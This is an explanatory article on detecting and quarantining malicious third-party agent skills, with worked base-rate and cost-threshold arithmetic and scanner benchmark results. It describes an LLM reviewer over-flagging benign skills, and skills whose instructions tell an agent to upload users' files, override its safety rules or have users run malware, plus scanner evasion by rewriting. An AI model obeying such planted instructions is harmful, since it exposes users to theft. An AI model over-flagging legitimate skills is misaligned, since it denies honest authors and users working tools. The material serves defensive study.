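# Quarantining Suspicious Third-Party Agent Skills: Detection Signals and the Cost of False Positives

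## Agent skills, their auditors and what quarantine means

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with code, that an AI agent loads to do a particular kind of task, such as filling in a PDF form or making a phone call. The agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can open files, run commands and use online services for its user. The AI company Anthropic released the format for its Claude software on October 16, 2025, and many other agents have since adopted it, as Cano Gabarda (2026) notes in *Agent Skills*.

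Anyone can write a skill, and public marketplaces or indexes called skill hubs, such as ClawHub and skills.sh, make it easy to install one that a stranger wrote. One hub, SkillsMP, indexes more than four million skill files, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

Some third-party authors write skills that steal from users, so hubs, companies and individual users check skills before an agent loads them. The auditor that does the checking may be a scanner, a language model, a human reviewer or some combination. Auditors rely on detection signals, which are observable features of a skill, its publisher or its behaviour that change the probability that it is malicious. Legitimate skills share many features with malicious ones, since they also run shell commands, read configuration files and send passwords to the services that issued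 them. Lax auditing therefore exposes users to theft, while strict auditing shuts out honest authors and deprives users of working tools. Quarantine, which means holding a skill back until someone has reviewed it, is an attempt to avoid both errors, but it also has costs.

### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

A skill for summarising CSV files is a folder, and the official format, Agent Skills' *Specification*, requires only one file in it, SKILL.md. The file starts with a header that gives the skill's name and describes, in at most 1,024 characters, what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow in ordinary prose, in any layout the author likes. Here they tell the agent to open the file, check the column headings, run the script, and report the averages and missing values. Optional subfolders hold scripts (here, a short Python program that computes the statistics),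 reference documents, and assets such as templates.

An agent loads a skill's files in stages. At startup, it reads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per skill. If the user then asks what is in a file of sales figures, the model matches the request to a skill's description and reads that skill's entire SKILL.md into its context, the text it works from. It opens the skill's other files only when the task needs them.

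Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes the same sequence and adds that the agent can run a bundled script without reading it. This saves tokens, but the agent can't be relied on to notice that a script is doing something odd, because the model may never see the code it executes.

Nothing in this sequence separates the skill from the agent's other capabilities. The text of SKILL.md joins the same context as the user's request, and the scripts run with the agent's own privileges. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research group, describes this as a lack of isolation between a skill's logic and the agent's authority. A malicious skill can act through any account the agent is already logged in to, so even a CSV summariser can read the user's email if the agent can.

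The header has an optional field, `allowed-tools`, which the specification defines as a list of tools approved in advance, so it does not necessarily confine a skill to those tools. The specification also marks the field as experimental and says support may differ between agents. Browser extensions run in a sandbox, an environment that cuts them off from most of the machine, whereas agents "operate with the full privileges you grant them", according to the security researcher Ian Ahl, quoted in The Hacker News's account of a report by the security company Permiso.

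### Code and instructions

Yang and colleagues separate two channels through which an attacker can do harm. In the familiar code channel, the attacker puts malicious commands in a bundled script. *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by the security company Koi, describes a skill named better-polymarket that did this. It offered a search tool for the betting site Polymarket, and the search code looked functional. But one line, around line 180 among hundreds of lines of ordinary code, fetched a command from the attacker's server and ran it. Anyone who used the search gave the attacker an interactive session on their machine.

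An attack through the instruction channel needs no code. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a CSV summariser much like the harmless one above, except that the last step in SKILL.md tells the agent to upload the user's file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. An agent that follows its instructions will send the data. Attackers also write instructions for the user, with a setup section that asks the user to paste a command into the terminal or download and run a program.

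Ordinary malware scanners are built to inspect code. They compare files with signatures, which are known patterns of malicious programs, and with records of files and web addresses that have caused trouble before. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, explains that VirusTotal, Google's scanning service, does this by pooling the verdicts of around seventy antivirus engines. The method works well on a known trojan in a scripts folder. But a sentence that asks an agent to upload a file matches no signature, and the same sentence might be legitimate in a backup skill.

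VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a skill that posed as a Yahoo Finance tool. No antivirus engine flagged it, because the package held almost no code. Its SKILL.md instructed Windows users to download a password-protected archive from elsewhere and run the program inside. Several engines detected that program as malicious when they scanned it, but it was not part of the skill, and VirusTotal concluded that the workflow itself was the malware.

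*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Snyk (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), calls this natural language malware and points out that writing it takes no deep technical knowledge. To catch it, an auditor has to work out what would happen if someone followed its instructions. Auditors therefore now supplement signatures with language-model reviewers, which read the skill, and with sandbox runs, which execute it in isolation and record the results.

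### ClawHavoc

ClawHub began scanning skills because of a malware campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. The hub serves OpenClaw, an agent that runs on users' own computers and became very popular in early 2026. At the time, anyone with a week-old account on the code-hosting site GitHub could publish there, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. On February 1, 2026, Koi disclosed that 341 of the hub's 2,857 skills were malicious, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. Those skills had professional-looking documentation, but a "Prerequisites" section required the user to install a helper program first. On Macs, the helper was Atomic Stealer, rented malware that collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Two larger counts followed, but the three cover different sets of skills and don't form one series. In *ClawHavoc*, the Chinese security company Antiy counted 1,184 malicious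 packages as of February 5, including ones ClawHub had already removed, because it searched the hub's whole history. Koi updated its own count to 824 on February 16, when the hub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. About a week after Koi's first report, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published on ClawHub.

### Four responses to a flag

A flag is an auditor's report that a skill may be harmful. It does not determine what happens to the skill. The possible responses differ in whether people can still install the skill and whether a review is pending.

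| Response | Can users install the skill? | Is a review pending? |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Yes | No |
| Warn | Yes | Left to the user |
| Quarantine | No | Yes, and the auditor owes a decision |
| Block | No | No |

When Anthropic's skill scanning for Claude cannot fully verify a skill, it warns the user instead of blocking the skill. The skill stays usable behind a caution banner that the user has to acknowledge. Anthropic advises users to review the skill carefully and to use it only if they trust the source. This leaves the review to users who may not know how to read a Python script.

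When an auditor quarantines a skill, the auditor remains responsible for reviewing it. ClawHub's moderation holds, as OpenClaw's documentation calls them, can hide a listing while staff investigate. Staff can lift a hold once they confirm a false positive, which is a benign skill that the auditor treated as malicious. With a block, the auditor doesn't commit to a review. The publisher may be able to appeal, but if they don't, the block stays in place.

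Quarantine therefore differs from a block mostly in how long it lasts. It delays an honest author for as long as the review takes, and if nobody ever reviews the skill, the quarantine has the same effect as a block.

People use these words loosely. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that hubs block skills with critical findings "pending manual review", which is quarantine as the table defines it. OpenClaw's documentation for ClawHub groups "held, quarantined, revoked, or hidden" together as outcomes. ClawHub also has a separate "pending" state for skills whose checks have not finished, which is not quarantine because nobody yet suspects those skills.

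Whatever its responses are called, an auditor needs a rule for when to move from one to a stricter one. The threshold is the score, severity or confidence at which it does so.

### Malicious, suspicious, risky and benign

Auditors need a more precise criterion than "dangerous", because a skill can be dangerous without anyone meaning harm. When VirusTotal examined ClawHub in February 2026, it found many skills with passwords written into the code or careless handling of user input, and separated them from skills built to steal. Yang and colleagues turn this distinction into two dimensions: intent, which is whether the author designed the skill to compromise its user, and harm, which is whether the skill's behaviour can cause damage, whatever the author meant.

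A skill made with malicious intent is malicious even if it would do no damage. One clear case is lost-bitcoin, a ClawHavoc skill that was presented as a way to find forgotten cryptocurrency and required the user to first run a downloaded program.

A skill is suspicious if a reviewer cannot determine the intent behind it. For Yang and colleagues, this includes skills with unexplained instructions that are hidden or scrambled. A CSV summariser would be suspicious if it contained a long block of encoded text that neither its description nor its script explained.

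A skill is risky if its intent is honest but its behaviour could cause harm. One example is the heartbeat skill of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Every few hours, the agent runs the skill unsupervised, checks Moltbook's website for a new version of the skill's instructions and downloads any it finds. The skill also handles the user's access key in plain text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe that this arrangement would let the site's operator take over the agents of all its users, some 1.5 million people. They do not suggest that the operator plans to do so.

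That leaves benign skills, which have honest intent and no identified harm. One example is Clawcall, which makes phone calls for its user. It looks a little like theft because it sends a secret key over the network, but it sends the key to the service that issued it, which is how logging in works.

Intent is the hardest thing to judge. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list the skill moltbookagent as confirmed malicious, although they say it takes "no malicious action per se". It inserts odd Unicode characters into everything the agent writes and contains text meant to override the agent's safety rules. Another reviewer could reasonably have called it suspicious rather than malicious. When Yang and colleagues re-examined 157 skills that earlier researchers had labelled malicious, they confirmed 95.

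A powerful skill is not automatically a bad one. ClawHub reports a risk level separately from an audit status, and OpenClaw explains the risk level with the question "How much power is here?" For example, a skill that can publish under its user's name has considerable power but may still do exactly what its description promises.

### Counting the errors

Four measures describe how well an auditor sorts skills. As a hypothetical example, suppose an auditor examines 100 skills, 10 malicious and 90 benign.

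| | Malicious | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of all skills that are malicious (here 10 of 100, or 10%). Recall is the share of malicious skills that the auditor flags (8 of 10, or 80%). The false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of benign skills that the auditor flags (9 of 90, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious (8 of 17, or 47%).

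People often confuse FPR with precision. In this example, more than half of the auditor's flags are wrong, although "10% false positives" sounds as though nine in ten are right. An honest author wants to know the FPR because it is the chance that the auditor will flag an honest skill. The reviewer who checks the 17 flagged skills cares more about precision.

The table has no column for risky or suspicious skills, and how they are counted can change the result a great deal. Suppose that 6 of the 9 wrongly flagged skills have an unsafe update mechanism like Moltbook's. Counting those 6 as correct flags gives a precision of 14 in 17, or 82%, and an FPR of 3 in 84, or under 4%, even though the auditor has not improved. Yang and colleagues left both classes out of their tests because the scanners they studied do not explicitly distinguish them, so their false positive rates refer only to benign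 skills.

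## Theory: how prevalence and costs set the threshold

A flag raises the probability that a skill is malicious, but the resulting probability also depends on how common malicious skills are. Given that probability, the choice between allowing, blocking and quarantining the skill depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### What a flag is worth

In the example above, 10 of the 100 skills were malicious. The share in real hubs is usually far lower. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, a prevalence of 0.16%. At that rate, a hub of 100,000 skills has about 160 malicious ones, and the other 99,840 can be treated as benign for simplicity.

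Suppose the hub runs a scanner with a recall of 93.0% and an FPR of 6.3%, the rates Yang and colleagues measured for the best performer in their tests. It flags about 149 of the 160 malicious skills and about 6,290 of the 99,840 benign ones. Of these roughly 6,439 flags, 2.3% are correct.

The general formula is Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of a flag given malice into the chance of malice given a flag:

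precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × FPR)

Odds make the mental arithmetic easier. A flag multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by recall divided by FPR, here 93.0 ÷ 6.3, or about 15. That is respectable evidence, but the odds started at 1 to 624, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 42.

The next table repeats the calculation for two higher prevalences. The first is 0.3%, the share of skills in Koc and colleagues' dataset that ClawHub's automated review labeled malicious. The second is 12%, the share that Koi's audit found to be malicious during the ClawHavoc campaign.

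| Prevalence | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged | Precision | Chance that an unflagged skill is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 149 | 6,290 | 2.3% | 0.012% |
| 0.3% | 279 | 6,281 | 4% | 0.022% |
| 12% | 11,160 | 5,544 | 67% | 1.0% |

The scanner is the same in every row, and it flags nearly the same number of benign skills. An auditor who learned during an attack campaign that two in three flags are correct would be badly wrong to assume the same rate after a few quiet months.

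Axelsson (2000) made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper's example is a small computer installation that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits what such a system can do. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

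For skills, at 0.16% prevalence, raising recall from 93% to 100% lifts precision only from 2.3% to 2.5%. Halving the false positive rate (FPR) instead, from 6.3% to 3.15%, lifts precision to 4.5%. For half of all flags to be right, the FPR has to fall to about 0.15%, roughly a fortieth of its current level.

That isn't out of reach. When *MalSkills* (2026) ran its detector over about 150,000 skills from seven registries, it flagged only 620, and manual review confirmed 400 of them as malicious. If nearly all the rest of the collection was benign, the FPR was about 0.15%. (Nobody knows how many malicious skills the detector missed, so this may have cost it some recall.)

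Published precision figures can overstate how precise a scanner would be on a hub, because benchmarks contain a much higher share of malware. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) reports a precision of 96.95% for its scanner on one benchmark, with a recall of 95.05% and an FPR of 7.06%. These figures imply that about 70% of the test skills were malicious. At 0.16% prevalence, the same recall and FPR give a precision of 2.1%. On another benchmark the scanner's FPR was 1.20%, which would give a precision of about 11% at that prevalence. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision is misleading when the test data contain too much of the rare class, and recommends discussing false positives in relation to the base rate so that readers can see how much work they cause.

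*After the Party* (2026) measured scanner precision against its own reference judgement of which listings deserved a flag. After weighting, that judgement covered 24% of the cases that no scanner had flagged. High precision is easy to reach when the target is that common, so the study's precisions of 51% to 75% for three scanners on ClawHub can be consistent with the argument above, even though malware is rare there. These precisions are weak evidence of how many flagged skills would steal anything.

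### When holding a skill costs least

A precision of 2.3% sounds like a reason to ignore the scanner. Whether it is depends on the costs.

Let p be the probability that a particular skill is malicious, given everything the auditor knows about it. Let M be the harm from letting a malicious skill through, and B the harm that refusing a benign skill does to its author and the people who would have used it. A review takes effort r, and if the skill is benign, the delay causes harm d. For now, we assume the reviewer never makes a mistake.

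| Decision | Cost if malicious | Cost if benign | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | M | 0 | pM |
| Block | 0 | B | (1 − p)B |
| Quarantine | r | r + d | r + (1 − p)d |

Quarantine beats allowing when r + (1 − p)d is less than pM. Solving for p gives the lower threshold:

p > (r + d) ÷ (M + d)

It beats blocking when r + (1 − p)d is less than (1 − p)B, which gives the upper one:

p < 1 − r ÷ (B − d)

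If we assume, for illustration, that M = 1,000, B = 20, r = 2 and d = 1, the lower threshold is 3 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.3%, and the upper one is 1 − 2 ÷ 19, or about 89.5%. Between these thresholds, holding the skill gives the lowest expected loss.

| Skill | p | Allow | Block | Quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged, prevalence 0.16% | 0.012% | 0.1 | 20.0 | 3.0 |
| Not flagged, prevalence 12% | 1.0% | 10.1 | 19.8 | 3.0 |
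| Flagged, prevalence 0.16% | 2.3% | 23.1 | 19.5 | 3.0 |
| Flagged, prevalence 12% | 67% | 668 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Almost certainly malicious | 95% | 950 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

So a flag that is wrong 97 times in 100 can still justify quarantine, but it is a much weaker reason to block. In the third row, blocking costs 19.5 and allowing costs 23.1, so a modest change in M or B would reverse their order. Quarantine has by far the lowest cost in that row, and would keep it until M fell below about 130.

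In the second row, during a campaign, even a skill that passed the scan has a 1% chance of being malicious, well above the lower threshold. Given these costs, the hub should hold every skill until someone has reviewed it.

Security researchers often defend strict scanning by saying that a miss does more harm than a false alarm. *SkillAudit* (2026), for example, says this of its own scanner, which over-reports some minor findings. The claim is plausible for a single miss compared with a single false alarm. But at 0.16% prevalence the scanner flags about 42 benign skills for each malicious one, so blocking every flagged skill is better than allowing them all only if M is more than 42 times B, not just larger than B.

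*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security. Acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes a policy of waiting. Medicine has a two-threshold rule much like the one above. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, advise doctors to withhold treatment when disease is improbable, to treat without further testing when it is probable enough, and to order the test only when the probability falls in between.

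Skill quarantine is probably most similar to spam filtering. In *Cost-sensitive three-way email spam filtering*, Zhou, Yao and Luo (2014) added a "suspected" folder between the inbox and the spam folder. They calculated both cut-offs from the costs of mistakes, whereas the cut-offs in earlier three-way filters were set by intuition. Their filter misclassified fewer legitimate emails as spam. However, email recipients review the suspected folder themselves, so it is partly a warning, while a hub that quarantines a skill has to find a reviewer.

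The costs must also satisfy r + d ≤ B for quarantine ever to be worthwhile. Otherwise, reviewing a skill would cost more than blocking it, even if the skill were certainly benign. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers the general question of when a set of costs is reasonable.

### Fallible reviewers and long queues

Reviewers make mistakes. In the study by Liu and colleagues, two researchers independently examined skills that had behaved suspiciously in a sandbox, and they agreed 94.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues later upheld only 95 of the 157 resulting "malicious" labels.

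Suppose a reviewer releases a share m of the malicious skills and rejects a share w of the benign ones. Quarantine then costs

r + (1 − p)(d + wB) + pmM

With m and w both at 5% (again an illustration), the lower threshold rises only from 0.3% to 0.4%, but the upper one falls from 89.5% to about 24%. The upper threshold falls so far because M is large: a 1-in-20 chance of releasing a malicious skill has an expected cost of 50, more than the cost of blocking any honest skill. For a skill flagged in mid-campaign, at p = 67%, the expected cost is now about 36 for quarantine and 6.6 for blocking. When a skill is very probably malicious, review by a fallible person mostly adds a chance of releasing it.

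m is unlikely to stay constant. Axelsson found no evidence from intrusion detection on how many false alarms an operator can tolerate, and used evidence from the control rooms of power stations and paper mills instead. That evidence suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. At 0.16% prevalence, about 98 of every 100 skill flags are false alarms, and a reviewer who has released 42 harmless skills in a row may not read the next one very closely.

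The number of flags can also exceed what reviewers have time to check. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 6,439 flags takes about 1,600 hours, or 40 weeks for one person working full time. That is nearly 11 hours per malicious skill caught. During a campaign at 12% prevalence, the total rises to about 4,200 hours, but each malicious skill takes only 22 minutes to find. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues didn't have time to check by hand every skill their detectors had flagged on ClawHub.

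A backlog changes the cost rule, because skills that wait longer have a larger d. With a perfect reviewer and the other costs as before, the range for quarantine shrinks from both ends:

| Cost of delay, d | Quarantine is cheapest from | to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 89.5% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 86.7% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 80.0% |
| 15 | 1.7% | 60.0% |
| 18 | never | never |

Suppose each week of waiting adds a cost of 1 for a benign skill. Three full-time reviewers would clear the 6,439 flags in about 13 weeks, with an average wait of just under 7 weeks, and quarantine would remain the best choice for any skill with a probability of being malicious between 0.9% and 85%. A single reviewer would need 40 weeks, and the average wait would be 20 weeks, so quarantine would never have the lowest cost. The hub would do better to block or allow each skill immediately, although the two options have nearly equal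 costs for an ordinary flagged skill.

That assumes a fixed number of flags, but new skills keep arriving. ClawHub gained more than 7,800 skills in the first half of February 2026. Even if all of them had been benign, an FPR of 6.3% would have produced about 490 flags, or more than 120 hours of review in roughly two weeks, so a single full-time reviewer's backlog would have kept growing.

A hub could shorten the queue by running a second scanner over the flagged skills and holding only those it also flags. If the second scanner had the same recall and FPR and erred independently of the first, the 6,439 flags would shrink to about 535, precision would rise to 26%, and the review would take 134 hours, but the hub would miss about ten more malicious skills. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because Yang and colleagues found that false positives in different detectors often have similar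 causes. A benign skill flagged by one scanner is therefore probably more likely than average to be flagged by another.

### Where the premises are weak

The rule requires a probability, and most scanners don't produce one. Yang and colleagues describe how two of ClawHub's scanners calculate their scores. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard starts at 100 and subtracts a penalty for each finding based on its severity. NVIDIA's SkillSpector adds up severity points and multiplies the total if the skill contains executable scripts, so a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance that the skill is malicious. In the data of Koc and colleagues, a skill that openly copies a user's meeting notes to local files scored 100 on SkillSpector, and ClawHub's review rightly passed it. Of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, 192 had no SkillSpector issues, presumably because the evidence lay in bundled code or the package's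 origins, which SkillSpector doesn't fully cover.

*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to estimating a probability. Its gateway asks a language model for a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. By default, it blocks skills labelled malicious with a confidence of at least 0.7 and quarantines those labelled suspicious with a confidence of at least 0.5. But a confidence of 0.5 in the label "suspicious" isn't a 50% chance of malice. If it were, then with r = 2 and d = 1 the quarantine cut-off would make sense only if M were 5, a very small loss for a theft.

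A score is calibrated if, among skills given a 20% chance of being malicious, about one in five is malicious. An auditor can check this by reviewing a random sample from each band of scores. This is slow when few skills are malicious. At 2.3% precision, reviewing a sample of 400 flagged skills takes 100 hours and finds about nine malicious ones.

M also varies, because the damage depends on what the user's agent can reach. A malicious CSV summariser might do almost no damage if the agent running it is confined to an empty test machine. With M = 10, the lower threshold rises to 27%, and an ordinary flagged skill should go straight through. For an agent with access to a company's payment system, M might be 100,000, and the lower threshold would drop to 0.003%, below the chance of malice in a skill that the scanner has passed. No single setting for a whole hub can suit both users. A company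 that knows what its own agents can reach can choose a threshold better than the hub can.

Average prevalence is uncertain. Liu and colleagues call their count of 157 malicious skills a lower bound, but if only the 95 labels that Yang and colleagues upheld are right, prevalence was 0.10% and precision drops to 1.4%. Malicious skills also arrive in bursts. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub repositories used a fake prerequisite, as the ClawHavoc skills did, and attributes the pattern to a few large campaigns. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise saw attackers upload many malicious skills at a time. The 0.16% average is therefore too high for the long quiet periods and too low for the short bursts.

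An auditor can adjust the threshold as prevalence changes. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the medical version of the rule wrongly treats a test's error rates as fixed. Many tests give a reading on a scale, and the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test. For a hub, this would mean flagging skills at lower scores during a campaign and at higher scores afterwards.

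Recall and FPR can also change when skills come from a new source. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested detectors on skills from sources kept out of training. One detector, SkillFortify, flagged 25.3% of the malicious skills and 49.9% of the benign ones. Under the odds formula, a flag at those rates roughly halves the odds that a skill is malicious, so in that collection the skills SkillFortify passed were more likely to be malicious than the ones it flagged.

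Finally, attackers can read published detection rules. Yang, Fu and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know that their gateway is in use and hasn't inspected its rules, although those rules are public. A more careful attacker would run the scanner privately and rewrite the skill until it passed. If that cut recall from 93% to 20%, precision at 0.16% prevalence would fall to 0.5%, and the scanner would still flag the same 6,290 benign skills.

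## Experiments on labelled skills: fixed rules and language-model reviewers

The calculations above took an auditor's recall and FPR as given. Researchers measure both by running the auditor on labelled skills and counting its mistakes. Yang and colleagues did this for six auditors in November 2026. All six are open source, so anyone can see how each one reaches a verdict from a skill's files.

### What the auditors look for

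The simplest signal is a static pattern, which is text or code that matches a rule written in advance. The documentation for an early version of NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* lists 64 checks, and three groups of them directly concern theft. Credential rules match code that reads SSH keys, tokens or passwords, or that collects environment variables, where programs often keep their secret keys. Download-and-execute rules match commands that fetch a script from the internet and run it immediately. Obfuscation rules match encoded text that a program decodes and runs, invisible characters, and letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. SkillSpector rates all of these HIGH severity, one level below CRITICAL.

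Benign skills also contain the patterns that fixed rules match, so a single match is weak evidence. The scanner skillscan-security, for instance, has a rule that flags undeclared network access. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the rule matched 48.3% of the malicious skills and 29.3% of the benign ones, so a match multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by only about 1.6.

Counting matches doesn't make fixed rules reliable. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) ran general-purpose malware rules over 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. The rules were written in YARA, a format analysts use to describe known malicious files. The malicious skills averaged 60 matches each and the benign ones 106, possibly because the benign skills contained more material.

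A data-flow rule is more discriminating because it follows a value through the code. For example, it can check whether a key that a script reads ends up in what the script sends to a server. SkillSpector rates a flow from credentials to the network as CRITICAL and a flow from a file to the network as HIGH. Combination rules are similar but cruder. The "chain rules" in skillscan-security match when secret access and network communication occur together.

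A data-flow rule should catch a CSV summariser whose script posts the user's sales file to a stranger. It will miss the upload if SKILL.md instructs the agent to do it in plain English, because there is no code to trace. It will also flag Clawcall, the legitimate phone-call skill, because Clawcall sends a secret key over the network.

One such match can determine SkillSpector's recommendation. In the version that NVIDIA documents, a CRITICAL finding adds 50 points, a HIGH one 25, a MEDIUM one 10 and a LOW one 5, and the total rises by 30% if the skill contains executable scripts. Any score above 50 leads to the recommendation "DO NOT INSTALL". A skill with one CRITICAL finding therefore scores 65 and gets that recommendation if it contains a script, but scores 50 and gets "CAUTION" if it contains only instructions.

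Clawcall's behaviour is ordinary for a skill with its purpose, but the same behaviour would be alarming in a CSV summariser. Auditors therefore also look for a mismatch between what a skill claims to do and what it does. Some of these checks are mechanical, such as comparing the permissions in the header with the capabilities in the code. Comparing the description with the behaviour requires some understanding of both, so SkillSpector uses a language model for that check.

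The broadest signal is a language model's judgement of intent, that is, whether everything the skill would have an agent do serves the stated task. The verdict depends on the model and on what its prompt tells it to look for.

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RouteGuard*, tested a signal from inside the model reading the skill. They measured how far the model's attention, the internal weighting of which words influence the output, shifted from the user's request to a passage in the skill. They report no FPR, and their F1 scores are inconsistent with their precision and recall, of which F1 is the harmonic mean. On one benchmark, they report an F1 of 0.75, but their precision of 80% and recall of 42% give 0.55.

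### Four ways to combine the signals

ClawHub's own static engine has no public name, so Yang and colleagues call it ClawHub-Mod. It uses only rules. Each match has a severity, and the engine turns the matches into a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. The researchers counted only "malicious" as a block. They also tested skillscan-security, which also uses only rules, under a strict policy that blocks a skill if it triggers designated matches or its combined score reaches 70.

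Cisco's skill-scanner runs its rules and data-flow checks, then puts the skill's contents into a single prompt and asks a language model for further findings. It merges the two lists, keeping the higher severity where they overlap, and blocks the skill if any finding is HIGH or CRITICAL. The model can add a finding or raise its severity, but it can't remove a finding the rules reported or lower its severity. If a rule wrongly gives a login command HIGH severity, the skill stays blocked even if the model correctly classifies the command as harmless.

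SkillSpector lets a model discard findings. Three specialised model calls check each file for particular problems, including a mismatch between declared and actual behaviour. Another pass then checks every finding, whether from the rules or the models, against the file it came from. Only findings confirmed with a confidence of at least 0.6 count towards the score, so this pass can remove true findings as well as false alarms.

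The remaining two auditors are agents, so the model chooses which files to open and what to search for. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard gathers context, audits the code against the description in SKILL.md, and then reviews its own candidate findings. One HIGH or two MEDIUM findings that survive this review are enough to lower the safety score to 60, which the researchers treated as a block.

The other agentic auditor, skill-vetter, is itself an agent skill. It instructs a coding agent to go through a checklist of warning signs and then check whether the permissions of the skill under review fit its purpose. The agent writes a report and gives a verdict without a scoring formula. In the experiment, it could read and search files but could not run code or use the web.

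### Results on 1,477 skills

Yang and colleagues assembled 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. Two came from public hubs, and the researchers rechecked those labels by hand. The other five contained attacks built for testing. The team ran each model-based auditor with the open-weight models Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 and with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each cell below gives recall, then FPR.

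| Auditor | Rules only | With Qwen3.6 | With DeepSeek-V4 | With GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod | 7.4% / 0% | – | – | – |
| skillscan-security | 85.1% / 50.4% | – | – | – |
| skill-scanner | 36.1% / 12.0% | 95.1% / 17.8% | 94.1% / 17.6% | 88.1% / 16.6% |
| SkillSpector | 52.0% / 17.3% | 68.7% / 7.0% | 85.8% / 10.3% | 94.2% / 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | – | 87.5% / 13.6% | 79.8% / 7.3% | 86.1% / 8.5% |
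| skill-vetter | – | 93.0% / 6.3% | 92.4% / 7.1% | 94.6% / 30.8% |

Fixed rules alone either miss most attacks or flag many harmless skills. Adding a model to skill-scanner more than doubled its recall but also raised its FPR, which was unavoidable because skill-scanner never removes a finding. SkillSpector's filter cut the tool's FPR from 17.3% to 7.0% with Qwen3.6, but with GPT-5.4 the model stages added more false alarms than the filter removed.

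A flag from skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by about 15, as calculated earlier. The factor is 11 for AI-Infra-Guard with DeepSeek-V4, 5 for skill-scanner with any of the three models, and 1.7 for skillscan-security. Skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 has the highest recall in the table, but its factor is a third of that for skill-vetter with the same model.

ClawHub-Mod produced no false positives on 591 benign skills, but this does not make it an ideal basis for automatic blocking. It caught only 66 malicious skills, about 61 of them from the one dataset drawn from ClawHub repositories, so its "malicious" rules probably fit attacks that the hub had already seen. Its true FPR could also be above zero. If it were 0.5%, the chance of seeing no false positives in 591 skills would still be about 5%. At that rate and a prevalence of 0.16%, only about 2.3% of its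 flags would be correct, the same as for skill-vetter with Qwen3.6.

The gap between rules and models is widest for attacks written as instructions. On OASB, a dataset whose attacks are written in natural language rather than code, skill-scanner found 7.5% of the malicious skills with its rules and 96.8% with Qwen3.6. The rules found none on Skill-Inject, a benchmark made by inserting hostile instructions into legitimate skills. Xiao and colleagues also measured a recall of zero for the static scanner on that benchmark.

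Some models detected real attacks less reliably than synthetic ones. On the 95 confirmed malicious skills from Liu and colleagues' collection, AI-Infra-Guard's recall was 72.6% with Qwen3.6 and 9.5% with DeepSeek-V4. With DeepSeek-V4, its recall on synthetic attacks was between 82% and 97%, so a hub that tested only on those would not have foreseen the drop.

### Why GPT-5.4 flagged five times as many benign skills

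When the researchers switched skill-vetter from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4, it caught 16 more malicious skills but also blocked 145 more benign ones, which raised its false positive rate from 6.3% to 30.8%.

The design could easily produce such a jump because the checklist includes warning signs such as credential access but leaves it to the model how literally to apply them. A model that treats these signs as grounds for rejection will block Clawcall, but one that looks into them further may find that the key goes to the service that issued it.

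A follow-up experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this explanation. They added text to skill-vetter's instructions telling the model, among other things, that intended authentication isn't theft, that insecure code alone doesn't justify refusal, and that it shouldn't excuse an attack once it had found one. They then tested both versions three times each on 150 malicious and 150 benign new skills. With GPT-5.4, average false positives fell from 66.3 to 8.7 and missed attacks from 10.7 to 6.3. With Qwen3.6, false positives fell only from 12.7 to 7.7.

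So GPT-5.4 could tell benign skills from malicious ones when its instructions explained the difference. It had apparently been following the original checklist too literally. The improvement carried over to SkillSafetyBench, a collection the researchers hadn't used to develop the changes. There, GPT-5.4's false positives fell from 7.7 to 1.7 among 112 benign skills.

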